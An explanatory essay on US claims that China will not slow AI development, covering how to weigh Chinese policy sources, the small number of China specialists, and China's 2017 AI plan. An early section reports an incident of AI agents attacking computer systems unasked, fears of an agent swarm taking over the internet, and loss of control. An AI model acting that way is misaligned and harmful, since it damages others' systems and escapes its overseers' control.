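# China expertise, and the lack of it, in AI race and AI risk analysis

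## The argument that China will not slow down, and what it takes to check it

In the United States, debates over how fast artificial intelligence should advance often turn on a claim about China. The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set down the reasoning as he often hears it:

1. The United States must slow AI development before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
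2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So the United States cannot slow down.

Many people around the AI industry have told Thompson that they are not China experts, then defended American AI strategy by pointing at China. He does not claim to be an expert either, but he spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen people who work on China and AI, read the primary sources they sent him, and organized what he found most interesting under seven questions. His approach brings readers much closer to the evidence than those arguments do, though a dozen people chosen by one journalist are not a survey of the field, and they disagreed with one another.

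The argument predates 2026 and has blunter forms. *The AI ‘Race’*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, discussed "But what about China?" as a stock reply to proposals for regulation. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would lose the country its edge over China, according to Reuters, as relayed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

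### Which premises are about China

The conclusion, step 4, follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. Step 1 explains why it matters. A reader who sees no danger in fast development can accept step 4 without concern, but one who accepts all four steps has to conclude that the country must slow down and cannot.

Step 1 is a claim about AI alone. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives two reasons for fearing it more than he used to. First, he reports that AI systems have begun to do a growing part of the research that produces their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, in a 2026 incident, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei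 worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. Some researchers go further and count loss of control as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. AGI might quickly become superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. The term "AI race" usually refers to competition between the United States and China to reach AGI or superintelligence first.

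Step 2 mixes claims about China with claims about technology and war. "Cannot" is imprecise, since the United States could slow its companies if it chose to. People mean that slowing alone would do the country too much harm. How much harm depends on how far ahead American companies are and how quickly Chinese ones would catch up, which are factual questions about China. It also depends on what a lead would allow China to do. Those who fear the worst think it could give China a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals.

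Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, identifies three assumptions behind that idea, namely that AI development has a finish line, that the leader can hold its lead by denying rivals computer chips, and that the winner takes all. Graylin is a technology executive who spent 35 years building American companies' businesses in China, so he writes from field experience and not as a scholar of Chinese politics. He counters these assumptions with the example of the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't settle much, because people who expect a decisive advantage from AI think AI will design better AI, and nuclear weapons can't design better weapons. Most of this dispute doesn't depend on the rival being China.

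Amodei holds a milder version of step 2. Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as saying that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. This improves on "cannot" because it gives a number of months, which one can try to measure. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none of them had a clear answer.

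Step 3 is entirely about China, and it has two possible meanings. It may mean that China's leaders would refuse an agreement to slow down, or that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed if American ones slowed alone. The second claim could be false even if the first is true. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Chinese companies move faster because they follow closely behind American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have already proved, and buy specialised data once it is cheap. The article estimates that they are six or seven months behind now and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow in this way. These figures are rough and rest partly on the author's own judgement, but if they are anywhere near right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese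 AI whatever Beijing wanted.

### Aims, abilities and opinions

"China won't slow down" therefore packs together claims of three kinds, and specialists dispute all three.

One kind concerns the aims of Chinese policy, and the evidence for it is in plans, budgets and rules. Ryan Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, argues that the race framework obscures how different the two countries' goals are. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a policy that has shifted between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders thought the country's technology and economy were. On their account, a reader who generalises from one year's documents may be badly wrong about the next year's.

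What Chinese developers can build is a separate question, and the evidence on it is test scores, chip counts and engineers' judgement. Estimates of the gap with the American frontier differ. Graylin puts it at two to three months, well under ChinaTalk's figure. Qian thinks that many observers mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful abilities. Electricity is one of her examples. China generates about twice as much of it as the United States, but industry accounts for almost two-thirds of China's consumption, and no amount of power makes up for advanced chips that Chinese companies do not have.

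Checking the argument also requires knowing what Chinese officials and scientists think of the dangers. In a 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of extinction from AI. As its title indicates, the memo selects statements favourable to cooperation, and unfavourable ones would not be hard to collect.

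Evidence about one motive or plan is poor evidence about another. A leader can fear losing control of AI and still want every factory to adopt it by the end of the decade, and a company can try to build AGI in a country whose government has other plans for the technology. The reason for not slowing down also matters to anyone who hopes to persuade China to do so. Leaders who doubt the danger might respond to evidence of it, and leaders who think they are behind might respond to a guarantee that the country ahead will wait, but leaders who want to dominate their rivals might respond to neither.

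### How to weigh a Chinese source

Most of the evidence on aims and opinions is in documents and speeches, and their weight depends heavily on who issued them. The Communist Party stands above the government. Its top body is the Politburo Standing Committee, whose seven members belong to the 24-person Politburo. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, the Politburo meets monthly and also holds a study session on an emerging policy priority. The State Council is the government's cabinet. Premier Li Qiang told its first full meeting under him that its job was to carry out the Party's decisions faithfully (Cai, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang signals weaker role for State Council, analysts say*).

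The ministries and commissions sit below the cabinet. The most powerful for present purposes is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which has broad authority over the economy, according to Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Appendix A*. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, places the NDRC and the industry ministry on the side of speed, because both are central to AI Plus, the State Council's August 2025 policy for putting AI to use across industries and public services. The policy aims to spread the use of AI agents and new kinds of devices to above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) on the side of control. The CAC is a Party organ that regulates the internet and oversees online content, company filings about their algorithms, and security assessments. The science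 ministry has a smaller part and helped to issue trial rules for ethics review. Lee adds that the two sides overlap in practice, and the industry ministry, for instance, co-wrote rules on labelling AI-made content.

Alice Miller, who analysed China for the CIA from 1974 to 1990, sorts Chinese sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* treats this kind of judgement as what China-watching today has in common with China-watching in Mao's time. Applied to AI, Miller's approach gives a rough order, from most to least authoritative: a top leader's speech, a State Council plan, a ministry's rule, a technical standard, an article in a Party journal, a scholar's essay.

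The effect of a hypothetical sentence like "Developers must not train AI systems that they cannot control" depends on where it appears. If Xi says it to the Politburo, it becomes a political priority, and every ministry with a stake in AI has a reason to show that it is doing something, but companies do not yet have a legal duty. If the State Council puts it in a plan, particular ministries have to act on it, perhaps by a deadline. If the CAC then writes it into a rule, companies have to comply and officials can punish them, so a developer may care more about the rule than about the speech, even though the speech outranks it. A technical standard would define "control" and set out a way to test for it. Most Chinese standards are voluntary, but they can show where rules are heading. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read a standards body's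 roadmap this way, as a sign of growing concern about loss of control.

In a less authoritative source, the same sentence would commit fewer people. In a Party journal article signed by a minister, it would express one institution's view or its attempt to win an argument with others. In a scholar's essay, it would mainly show that someone can say such a thing in public. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University is also a counsellor to the State Council, according to ChinaTalk, so an essay of his deserves more attention than one by a colleague without that access.

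Wording can also give a sentence more weight. The Party uses fixed phrases, called *tifa*, which its media repeat word for word. RAND, the American research organisation, finds that a *tifa*'s importance comes from its place in Party documents, which record a collective decision by the leaders, and not from how often a speech repeats it. So counting how often "AI safety" occurs in official texts does not measure how important it is to the Party.

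Headlines regularly omit these distinctions. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports on a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen said that "Development is paramount". Gao directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. The others on the panel were scholars and heads of research institutes. They are well connected and their agreement is worth knowing about, but none of them leads China. The headline of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, likewise attributes to "Beijing" warnings that came from one man, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Lee identifies the text as a signed essay in a journal affiliated with the CAC. An essay by a sitting minister carries more weight than most journal articles but less than a decision by the leadership.

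The most common mistake may be to treat the *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid that foreign reporters like to quote, as a guide to the Chinese government's views. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) points out that state ownership alone does not mean an outlet reflects what top officials think. Qi's article, which includes Speaker Johnson's remark, appeared in the *Global Times*. Readers can check the remark against Reuters, but the article's main claim, that "Chinese experts" see both American camps as united in wanting to contain China, is very weak evidence of the Chinese government's views.

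Some people doubt the old methods because China now has far more media, and foreigners have far more ways to learn about it, than when analysts worked mainly from official newspapers. Miller accepts that these things have changed but maintains that the premises behind the methods still hold. A more serious limit is that a statement's authority differs from its influence. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* describes the country's AI rules as the work of a mix of actors over several rounds of drafting, with Xi and other top leaders giving only general guidance. A rule may therefore have begun in an obscure essay. Readers can use the ranking to judge how far a statement commits the state, but they have to trace the drafting to find out where a policy came from.

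A last check is to ask whom Chinese experts are addressing. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers the suspicion that they voice concern about AI for the benefit of foreigners. Most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, and many come from speeches that were given to wholly Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. This makes the suspicion hard to believe, though it doesn't establish whether anyone in power was listening.

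### What a China specialist knows

Area studies is the study of one region through its language, history, institutions and sources, rather than through general theory that applies to any country. A China specialist in this sense works on contemporary China from Chinese-language sources or long field experience.

Knowing Chinese matters most when a term looks easy to translate. The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Chen's essay on the *anquan* risks of AI opens with hostile forces using faked audio and video to stir up unrest. Translating the word as "safety" throughout could make Chen, a security chief, sound like a researcher worried about losing control of AI. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is a much less ambitious goal.

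Context means knowing what came before well enough to tell a new commitment from a stock phrase, and knowing what Chinese readers see that foreigners do not. Jeffrey Ding, who began translating Chinese writing on AI while at Oxford, recalls in DigiChina's *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China’s AI Development* that he kept coming across documents nobody outside China had picked up. Contacts provide information that nobody writes down. Graham Webster, who edits the DigiChina translation project at Stanford, went to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai before explaining China's plan for global AI governance in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China’s Global AI Governance Plan*.

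China expertise does not supply the knowledge of machine learning that this analysis also needs. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interviewer asked Ding whether Chinese developers commonly used a certain technique for training language models on human feedback. Ding said he had not seen a Chinese paper that did so, but that his material stopped at 2022 and much of the engineering skill involved is very hard to make out from a published paper. Comparing chip supplies requires separate expertise. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts US compute, meaning the chips and processing time that train and run AI models, at nine times China's, while ChinaTalk cites an estimate of about sixteen times for the leading laboratories. A reader with perfect Chinese would still need to know which chips each estimate counts and how much a larger stock of them speeds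 up research.

Step 3 also relies on game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Graylin thinks much of the commercial rivalry is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. A China specialist can help determine which outcomes Beijing would prefer, and therefore which game the two countries are in. Working out what each side should do in that game doesn't require knowledge of China.

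## How many people study contemporary China, and what a shortage would mean

Not many people can do the checking described above. Jordan Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad tried to count them in a 2022 study for the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is the movement and funding network that produced much early work on existential risk from AI, and the study was meant to persuade its donors to fund more research on China. Schneider runs ChinaTalk and had spent six years working on China in think tanks. Prasad, a blogger and podcaster, helped estimate what a war between the United States and China would cost.

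Schneider and Prasad estimate that about 700 people outside the US government research contemporary China for a living. This is a personal estimate, for which Schneider drew on more than 250 recorded interviews with people in the field, at least 150 casual conversations and his own reading. They did not trace payrolls or publication records, which they suggest as work for someone with more funding, and they warn that some of their numbers could be off by a factor of two.

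### The 2022 tally

| Group | Rough number |
|---|---|
| Senior fellows at the most influential Washington think tanks | 15 |
| Research assistants in their twenties at the same think tanks | 24 |
| Federally funded research centres, such as RAND | 50 |
| American military universities | 100 |
| Academics whose work touches on China policy | 250 |

These groups add up to about 440. Schneider and Prasad seem to reach 700 by adding academics in other countries whose work reaches Washington, but in their summary they place all 700 in the United States and then call them "the 600". They also give two figures for the military colleges, two dozen and a hundred. They based their estimate of 250 academics on a programme that trains twenty China scholars every two years to make their work useful to policymakers. Over fifteen years that makes about 150 people, and the rest of the 250 is guesswork.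 The evidence therefore supports no estimate more precise than "several hundred".

The tally leaves out the intelligence agencies, whose staff numbers are hard for outsiders to judge. A former CIA analyst told Schneider that the agencies have too many people without China expertise working on China, because demand for analysis has grown faster than they can hire and train specialists.

Schneider and Prasad show how small the field is by comparing it with research on the policy of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed alone employs over 400 economists with doctorates. The American Economic Association has 23,000 members, and if half of them are practising academics and half of those do relevant work, nearly 6,000 economists contribute to the debate, or eight or nine for every China researcher. But the Fed defines relevant research very broadly. Schneider and Prasad concede in a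 footnote that an equally broad definition of China research, including historians and scholars of international relations, might raise their count of China researchers to 1,200, which would cut the ratio to about five to one. Neither ratio proves a shortage, since monetary policy may have more economists than it needs.

The breakdown by subject is more worrying than the total. Schneider and Prasad counted about three people on Chinese biotechnology, five on space, five on semiconductor policy, a dozen on decision-making at the top of the Party and twenty on the armed forces. When five people cover a subject, few others can catch their mistakes, and a doubtful interpretation shared by three of them will look to outsiders like expert consensus. The list does not include AI. The count also predates ChatGPT, and the field has presumably grown since. Thompson easily found a dozen people working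 on China and AI to consult in 2026.

Complaints about a shortage are much older than the present rivalry. In 1977 Michel Oksenberg, a China expert on the National Security Council staff, warned that within 15 to 20 years the government would not have even 25 to 35 first-rate China intelligence analysts in their forties and fifties unless it acted. In 2015 Peter Mattis, a former intelligence professional whom Schneider and Prasad quote, was making similar complaints about the study of China's military. The field may always have been too small, or specialists in any field may tend to think there should be more of them.

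### Students and jobs

Schneider estimated that think tanks and similar employers, such as political-risk firms, had only 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26. Many entry-level jobs required a two-year master's degree, after which most candidates had to intern for six months or more before getting a full-time offer. He and Prasad thought that $10 million over two years could double the number of young analysts entering the field. One of their reviewers, who had spent almost a decade at a leading think tank, doubted that money would be enough, because senior scholars at some institutions regard looking after junior staff as a drain on their time.

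Far fewer Americans study in China now than in the 2010s. About 15,000 were there in the 2011–12 school year, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Open Doors (2024), an annual survey of students who go abroad for academic credit, recorded 11,639 in 2018–19, 211 in 2021–22, when China's pandemic rules kept out almost all foreign students, and 469 the following year. According to Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?*, US embassy staff in Beijing contacted Chinese universities before January 2025 and counted 1,104. The US-China Education Trust (USCET), a Washington non-profit that promotes exchanges, now estimates fewer than 2,000 a year, most of them undergraduates on short programmes. These counts use different methods, so they cannot show exactly how fast numbers are recovering, but the recent ones are all far below the 2019 level.

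Americans are still interested in studying abroad. A record number went to Taiwan in 2024–25 and 46,663 went to Italy, according to *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026). Taiwan is a good place to learn Chinese, but *America's China Talent Challenge* (USCET, 2026) argues that nobody can fully understand mainland China from a distance.

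The group describes pressure from both the American and Chinese governments. Several federal programmes that sent Americans to China closed during the pandemic and remain closed or suspended for study there. They include Fulbright and Boren fellowships, the Critical Languages Scholarship, a language programme for school pupils and the Peace Corps. The group recommends restoring State and Education Department funding for Chinese language study and research in China, and creating a new fellowship for serious scholars. Some American states have passed laws that severely restrict dealings with China, and public universities in those states have cancelled study trips and banned orders of Chinese books and datasets. China has refused visas to some scholars because of what they study, and tighter censorship now affects its universities, media and official statistics.

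Students also worry about their careers. Amy Gadsden, who runs the University of Pennsylvania's China initiatives, says in *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026) that they constantly ask whether studying in China will keep them from getting a security clearance. USCET treats this fear as widespread and wants federal agencies to state plainly that training in China does not disqualify anyone. Meanwhile, some agencies that need people with experience of China are struggling to recruit them.

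Chinese money used to fill part of the gap. Lin Zhang, a communication scholar at the University of New Hampshire, wrote in reply to Schneider and Prasad that public universities like hers had relied heavily on Confucius Institutes, which the Chinese government sponsors, to pay for language teaching. Most American campuses have since closed theirs, and she asked who would pay instead.

USCET's working group expects a critical shortage of experts with experience in China within a decade, as today's specialists retire. Its members have spent their careers in exchange programmes, China scholarship and diplomacy, and the US Embassy in Beijing paid for their work, so they had reasons to find that exchanges matter. Even so, the fall in student numbers is well established, though its effect on expertise is harder to judge. Before the pandemic, more than 11,000 Americans a year were studying in China,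 and in 2022 Schneider counted 25 junior openings. Those figures suggest that think tanks lacked jobs far more than candidates. Most of the 11,000 would never have become analysts, so the loss that matters is among the few who stay long enough to read documents easily and learn how institutions work. On that loss, the group estimates only that the number of graduate students has fallen by an even larger proportion than the total.

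The number of Americans in China also doesn't measure how many people in the United States can read Chinese. Childs counts 254,458 students from China at American institutions in 2025–26. Zhang, who was born in China, thinks scholars like her could contribute more to policy if they had a better platform. A native speaker with an engineering degree may know little about how the Party drafts a directive, but would already know the language.

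An undergraduate who goes to Beijing in 2026 may not be an experienced analyst until the late 2030s. If AGI is only a few years away, student numbers therefore matter less than whether governments and AI companies consult existing specialists. A capable person can master a technical subject more quickly. Schneider and Prasad cite Saif Khan, a former lawyer who became a leading authority on US semiconductor policy in two years at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Learning Chinese to a professional standard, however, takes thousands of hours.

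### Whether better knowledge leads to better policy

The case for more specialists depends on policymakers using the specialists' knowledge. Schneider and Prasad wrote mainly about the risk of war between the United States and China over the next fifty years. They think the English-speaking world has the same weaknesses on AI safety, pandemics and other dangers, but for AI they offer little evidence beyond a list of research to commission.

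They describe how researchers influence officials, often through journalists. In a 2014 survey they cite, more than 200 senior American foreign policy practitioners rated newspapers as useful as classified information. Reporters get much of their analysis from academics and think tanks, so better research could reach officials who never read the original.

Schneider and Prasad give odds, which they call hunches, for the later steps. They put the chance that philanthropic money for research can influence global policy towards China at 80 to 90%, the chance that more money would improve the research at 75 to 90%, and the chance that the way the world deals with China could materially reduce the risk of catastrophe at 40 to 60%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is between 24 and 49%. Even if they all hold, the odds don't measure how much a given donation would reduce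 the risk.

As historical evidence, they cite cases in which, they argue, governments misread an adversary. Before 1941 the United States did not properly understand Japanese politics, including the rivalry between the army and the navy and the military's tense relationship with the Emperor. If it had, they suggest, it might have designed narrower export controls and sanctions that did not provoke the attack on Pearl Harbor. In Vietnam, American leaders underestimated Ho Chi Minh's nationalism and the friction between his movement and China, and might otherwise have been more conciliatory in the 1960s. In a third case, France, Britain and the United States failed to see in the 1930s that Hitler would not be content with limited gains.

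These examples make the claim plausible, but Schneider and Prasad chose them knowing how each case turned out. To support the case for more analysts, they would need to show that the missing knowledge was unavailable at the time and that leaders would have acted on it. If someone in Washington already understood Ho Chi Minh and the president did not listen, another ten experts might have made no difference. Nor can anyone assume that learning more about China will favour cooperation, since better knowledge would have supported restraint towards Vietnam but firmness towards Hitler.

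A longtime China-focused CIA analyst, whose reply Schneider posted anonymously, disagreed that lack of understanding is a major contributor to the risk of war or to the most important parts of US policy towards China. The analyst thought that material factors, ideology and the self-interest of organisations and states matter more, and that research can't easily shift the emotional basis of ideology. The analyst gave far lower odds than Schneider and Prasad that philanthropic funding could change either government's policy, but still supported their proposals, because research costs so little compared with defence spending that it is worth funding even if it rarely changes anything. Another commenter suspected that the typical think tank paper has almost no effect on policy.

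The analyst also distinguished secrets, which somebody knows and hides, from mysteries, which nobody knows. Most of the big strategic questions about China are mysteries, and even Xi may not have the answers. Whether he would accept an agreement to slow AI development could be one of them, if he has not made up his mind. A specialist can describe the pressures on him and rule out some bad guesses, but could not know what he will decide.

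Other claims in the AI debate are ordinary matters of fact, and the case for expertise is much stronger for these. According to Schneider and Prasad, senior US defence officials had claimed in speeches that China was spending about a hundred times as much on AI as it probably was, until CSET's research helped to correct them. Schneider and Prasad do not name a decision that changed as a result. Still, anyone who had used the original figure to argue for a larger American budget would have needed another reason, though the analyst may be right that such people usually find one.

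### What machine translation leaves undone

Software could make up for much of a shortage of language skills, but the main problem is interpretation. Yuen Yuen Ang, then a political scientist at the University of Michigan, told Congress in 2022 that China publishes a vast quantity of speeches and directives that outsiders can study. In the testimony that Schneider and Prasad quote, she calls collecting and translating them "tedious but not the hardest task". Interpreting them is harder because it requires knowledge of their context.

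Ang's example is "common prosperity", Xi's slogan for spreading wealth more evenly. Even someone who reads the speeches in a perfect translation might take them for a master plan. Ang thinks Xi told officials to adapt and experiment because he had not worked out how to restrain the excesses of capitalism without crushing entrepreneurs. The outcome also depends on how a huge bureaucracy communicates and carries out instructions, which she says foreign analysts have largely neglected.

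Schneider and Prasad wanted philanthropists to fund translation software tuned to Chinese government documents and a central database of those documents. General-purpose language models can now do much of the translation. A reader who knows no Chinese can get a usable English version of a State Council notice in minutes, check whether a quotation is real and see who issued the notice. People who make claims about Chinese policy therefore have much less excuse for not reading the documents.

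Suppose a directive tells provinces to "actively explore" a new use of AI. A program can translate the words correctly and still leave the reader unsure whether they are an order, a permission or an admission that Beijing has no plan yet. To decide, the reader needs to know whether the previous directive was firmer, whether money came with this one and whether provincial officials' careers depend on the result. A language model can help with some of this work, which Ang identifies as the hard part, for instance by finding earlier uses of the phrase. It will be less useful for what nobody wrote down, such as what the drafters argued about or which instructions local officials feel free to ignore.

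Translation can also hide ambiguity. The Chinese term for AGI has two meanings, and a translation program has to use one of them. A reader who sees only the English may never learn that the other was possible. Specialists know the term is ambiguous, so they can ask the program about the alternatives.

Leaving translation to software would also make it harder to train specialists. Ding, for example, got his start by translating. Without that work, beginners would lose a way of learning the context that Ang considers the hard part, and employers would have one less reason to hire them.

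## China's 2017 AI plan and the first accounts of a race

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That July, China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which runs to 2030, and people in American technology and defence quickly noticed it. A translation came out within two weeks, so people who cited the plan could read it in English.

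### What the State Council asked for

The plan sets targets for three dates. The table lists them as worded in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), with dollar conversions from Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018).

| By | Standing in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion ($22.5 billion) | RMB 1 trillion ($151 billion) | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
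| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | RMB 400 billion ($60 billion) | RMB 5 trillion ($754 billion) | First AI laws, and an ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | "The world's primary AI innovation center" | RMB 1 trillion ($151 billion) | RMB 10 trillion ($1.5 trillion) | More comprehensive laws and norms |

The amounts are targets for gross output, meaning what the industries should sell, not for government spending. A Chinese market research firm expected the core industry's output in 2017 to be about RMB 15 billion, so the first target required it to grow tenfold in three years.

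Most of the plan is a long list of technologies and their uses, including smart fisheries, surgical robots and court systems that analyse cases. The State Council hoped that AI would modernise Chinese industry and help with an ageing population. None of the plan's targets is AGI. The closest is a line on research into "hybrid and enhanced intelligence", where the State Council wanted "learning and reflection" to "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The line comes from a passage about people and machines working together, one of eight areas of theory on the list, but it sounds like a plan for superintelligence when quoted alone.

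In a short section on defence, the State Council asked officials to apply AI to military command, war-gaming and equipment. It wanted universities, companies and military units to keep in regular contact, and military technology to be put to civilian use as well. It was blunter about public order, writing that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and would be irreplaceable in maintaining social stability. It asked for biometric identification and new police products.

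The passages on ethics and safety deal mainly with jobs, privacy, legal responsibility and the testing of algorithms. The translators use both "safe" and "secure" for the Chinese word *anquan*, so the aim appears as "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in one place and "secure and controllable" AI in another. The State Council also proposed that countries study "robot alienation" together, but did not explain the phrase. In Marxist vocabulary, people are alienated when something they have made comes to rule them. The drafters may therefore have had loss of control in mind, though a two-word item in a list is weak evidence of that.

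### How such a plan takes effect

The State Council addressed *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) to provincial governments, ministries and the institutions it controls directly, and told them in the cover notice to "please carefully implement" it. It gave them no overall budget, and they were to make full use of existing money and let the market take the dominant role in allocating resources. A new office in the science ministry would coordinate the work.

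Each recipient then had to decide what the plan required of it. The industry ministry wrote a three-year action plan with measurable goals for products such as connected cars and service robots, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). According to Ding, the ministry asked thirty leading companies to help choose the indicators. The science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national platforms for self-driving cars, smart cities, medical imaging and voice technology. Some local officials had already acted before the plan appeared, including those in Tianjin, which had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier.

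The plan signaled priorities, and some of the work it covered had its own central funding. In February 2017 the government had made AI one of sixteen "megaprojects" in science and technology, a status that brings substantial research grants.

The 2017 plan was also part of a competition between ministries. A 2016 AI plan had given four agencies the job of building up the industry, but the 2017 plan put the science ministry's office in charge and left out the other three agencies. By the time the office opened four months later, fifteen government bodies were involved in it.

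### From industrial plan to race

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, urged the US government to respond to the plan with its own strategy. Ding also found a reference to China winning the "algorithm battles" in a National Security Council memo for President Trump on a seemingly unrelated subject, 5G mobile networks.

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, reportedly made a much more alarming claim to US intelligence officials that year, describing a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and saying that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in the *New Yorker* in April 2026. In the account relayed by Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Altman repeated the claim to officials over time, and when they asked for a source he said "I've heard things." One official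 who looked into it concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) attributes that conclusion to the intelligence agencies, but Futurism and Transformer mention only one official.

One official's conclusion, reported nine years later, can't rule out a secret programme. But the burden of proof was on Altman, and according to this account he never supported the claim. Nothing in the plan the State Council published that summer resembles such a project.

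Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a more modest argument to the Senate in 2018, about regulation and market share. He had an obvious interest in both. The hearing followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that if Congress restricted uses such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind competitors under different rules.

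The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, wrote in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." Its chairman, Schmidt, had reached his view of the plan well before the commission did its research. The commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

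Transformer describes Zuckerberg and the commission as worried about commercial and military rivalry. The idea that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage became popular in Washington later, mainly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By then "race" could also mean a race to AGI, and evidence of the earlier rivalry, such as the 2017 plan, isn't necessarily evidence that China is racing to build AGI.

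### What the translators made possible

Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania published their translation of the plan on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the original, together with an analysis, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). Readers who didn't know Chinese could now see for themselves how much of the plan concerned factories and hospitals.

The 2016 plan got less attention. Its English version, CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, uses an exchange rate from September 2022, more than six years after the original. That delay may help explain why so many foreigners thought Chinese AI policy began with the 2017 plan.

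Readers can misunderstand even a good translation. The English text refers to the "scale" of the AI industry, which some reports described as the size of the market. Ding checked the Chinese text and found that "gross output" was more accurate.

### Ding's four misconceptions

Ding published his report in March 2018 while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk. He used his own translations of Chinese texts, including a book on AI strategy by researchers at Tencent and a think tank under the industry ministry. He also talked to people who had consulted with the Chinese companies and institutions involved. But many of his figures came from consultancies and market research firms, which disagreed widely. One put total investment in Chinese AI companies at $2.6 billion, another at $9.6 billion.

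He tested four common beliefs, starting with the belief that Chinese AI planning began with the State Council's plan. He pointed to the 2016 plan, the megaproject, and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. Two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called that match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, also found that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set any targets.

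Ding also argued that China's central government guides AI development but does not run it as a single programme. Ministries, cities, companies and laboratories pursue their own interests within that guidance. His best evidence was the dispute over who should run AI policy.

To test whether China was winning an "AI arms race", he built an index of AI potential. He estimated each country's share of the world total for four drivers of AI development, then averaged the four shares.

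| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Business | AI companies; investment in 2012–16; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

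China's score was therefore about half that of the United States. Some people, including a senior Baidu executive, thought China's advantage in data would outweigh everything else. Ding replied that data would need to matter over four times as much as each of the other drivers for the scores to be equal, though by his own figures the multiple is slightly over five.

He called the index a first cut, and it measures data crudely, by counting phone users. China's share of start-up funding jumped from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and without that number its score falls from 17 to 14. The index also measures the inputs to AI development, which may be a poor guide to how good the resulting systems are.

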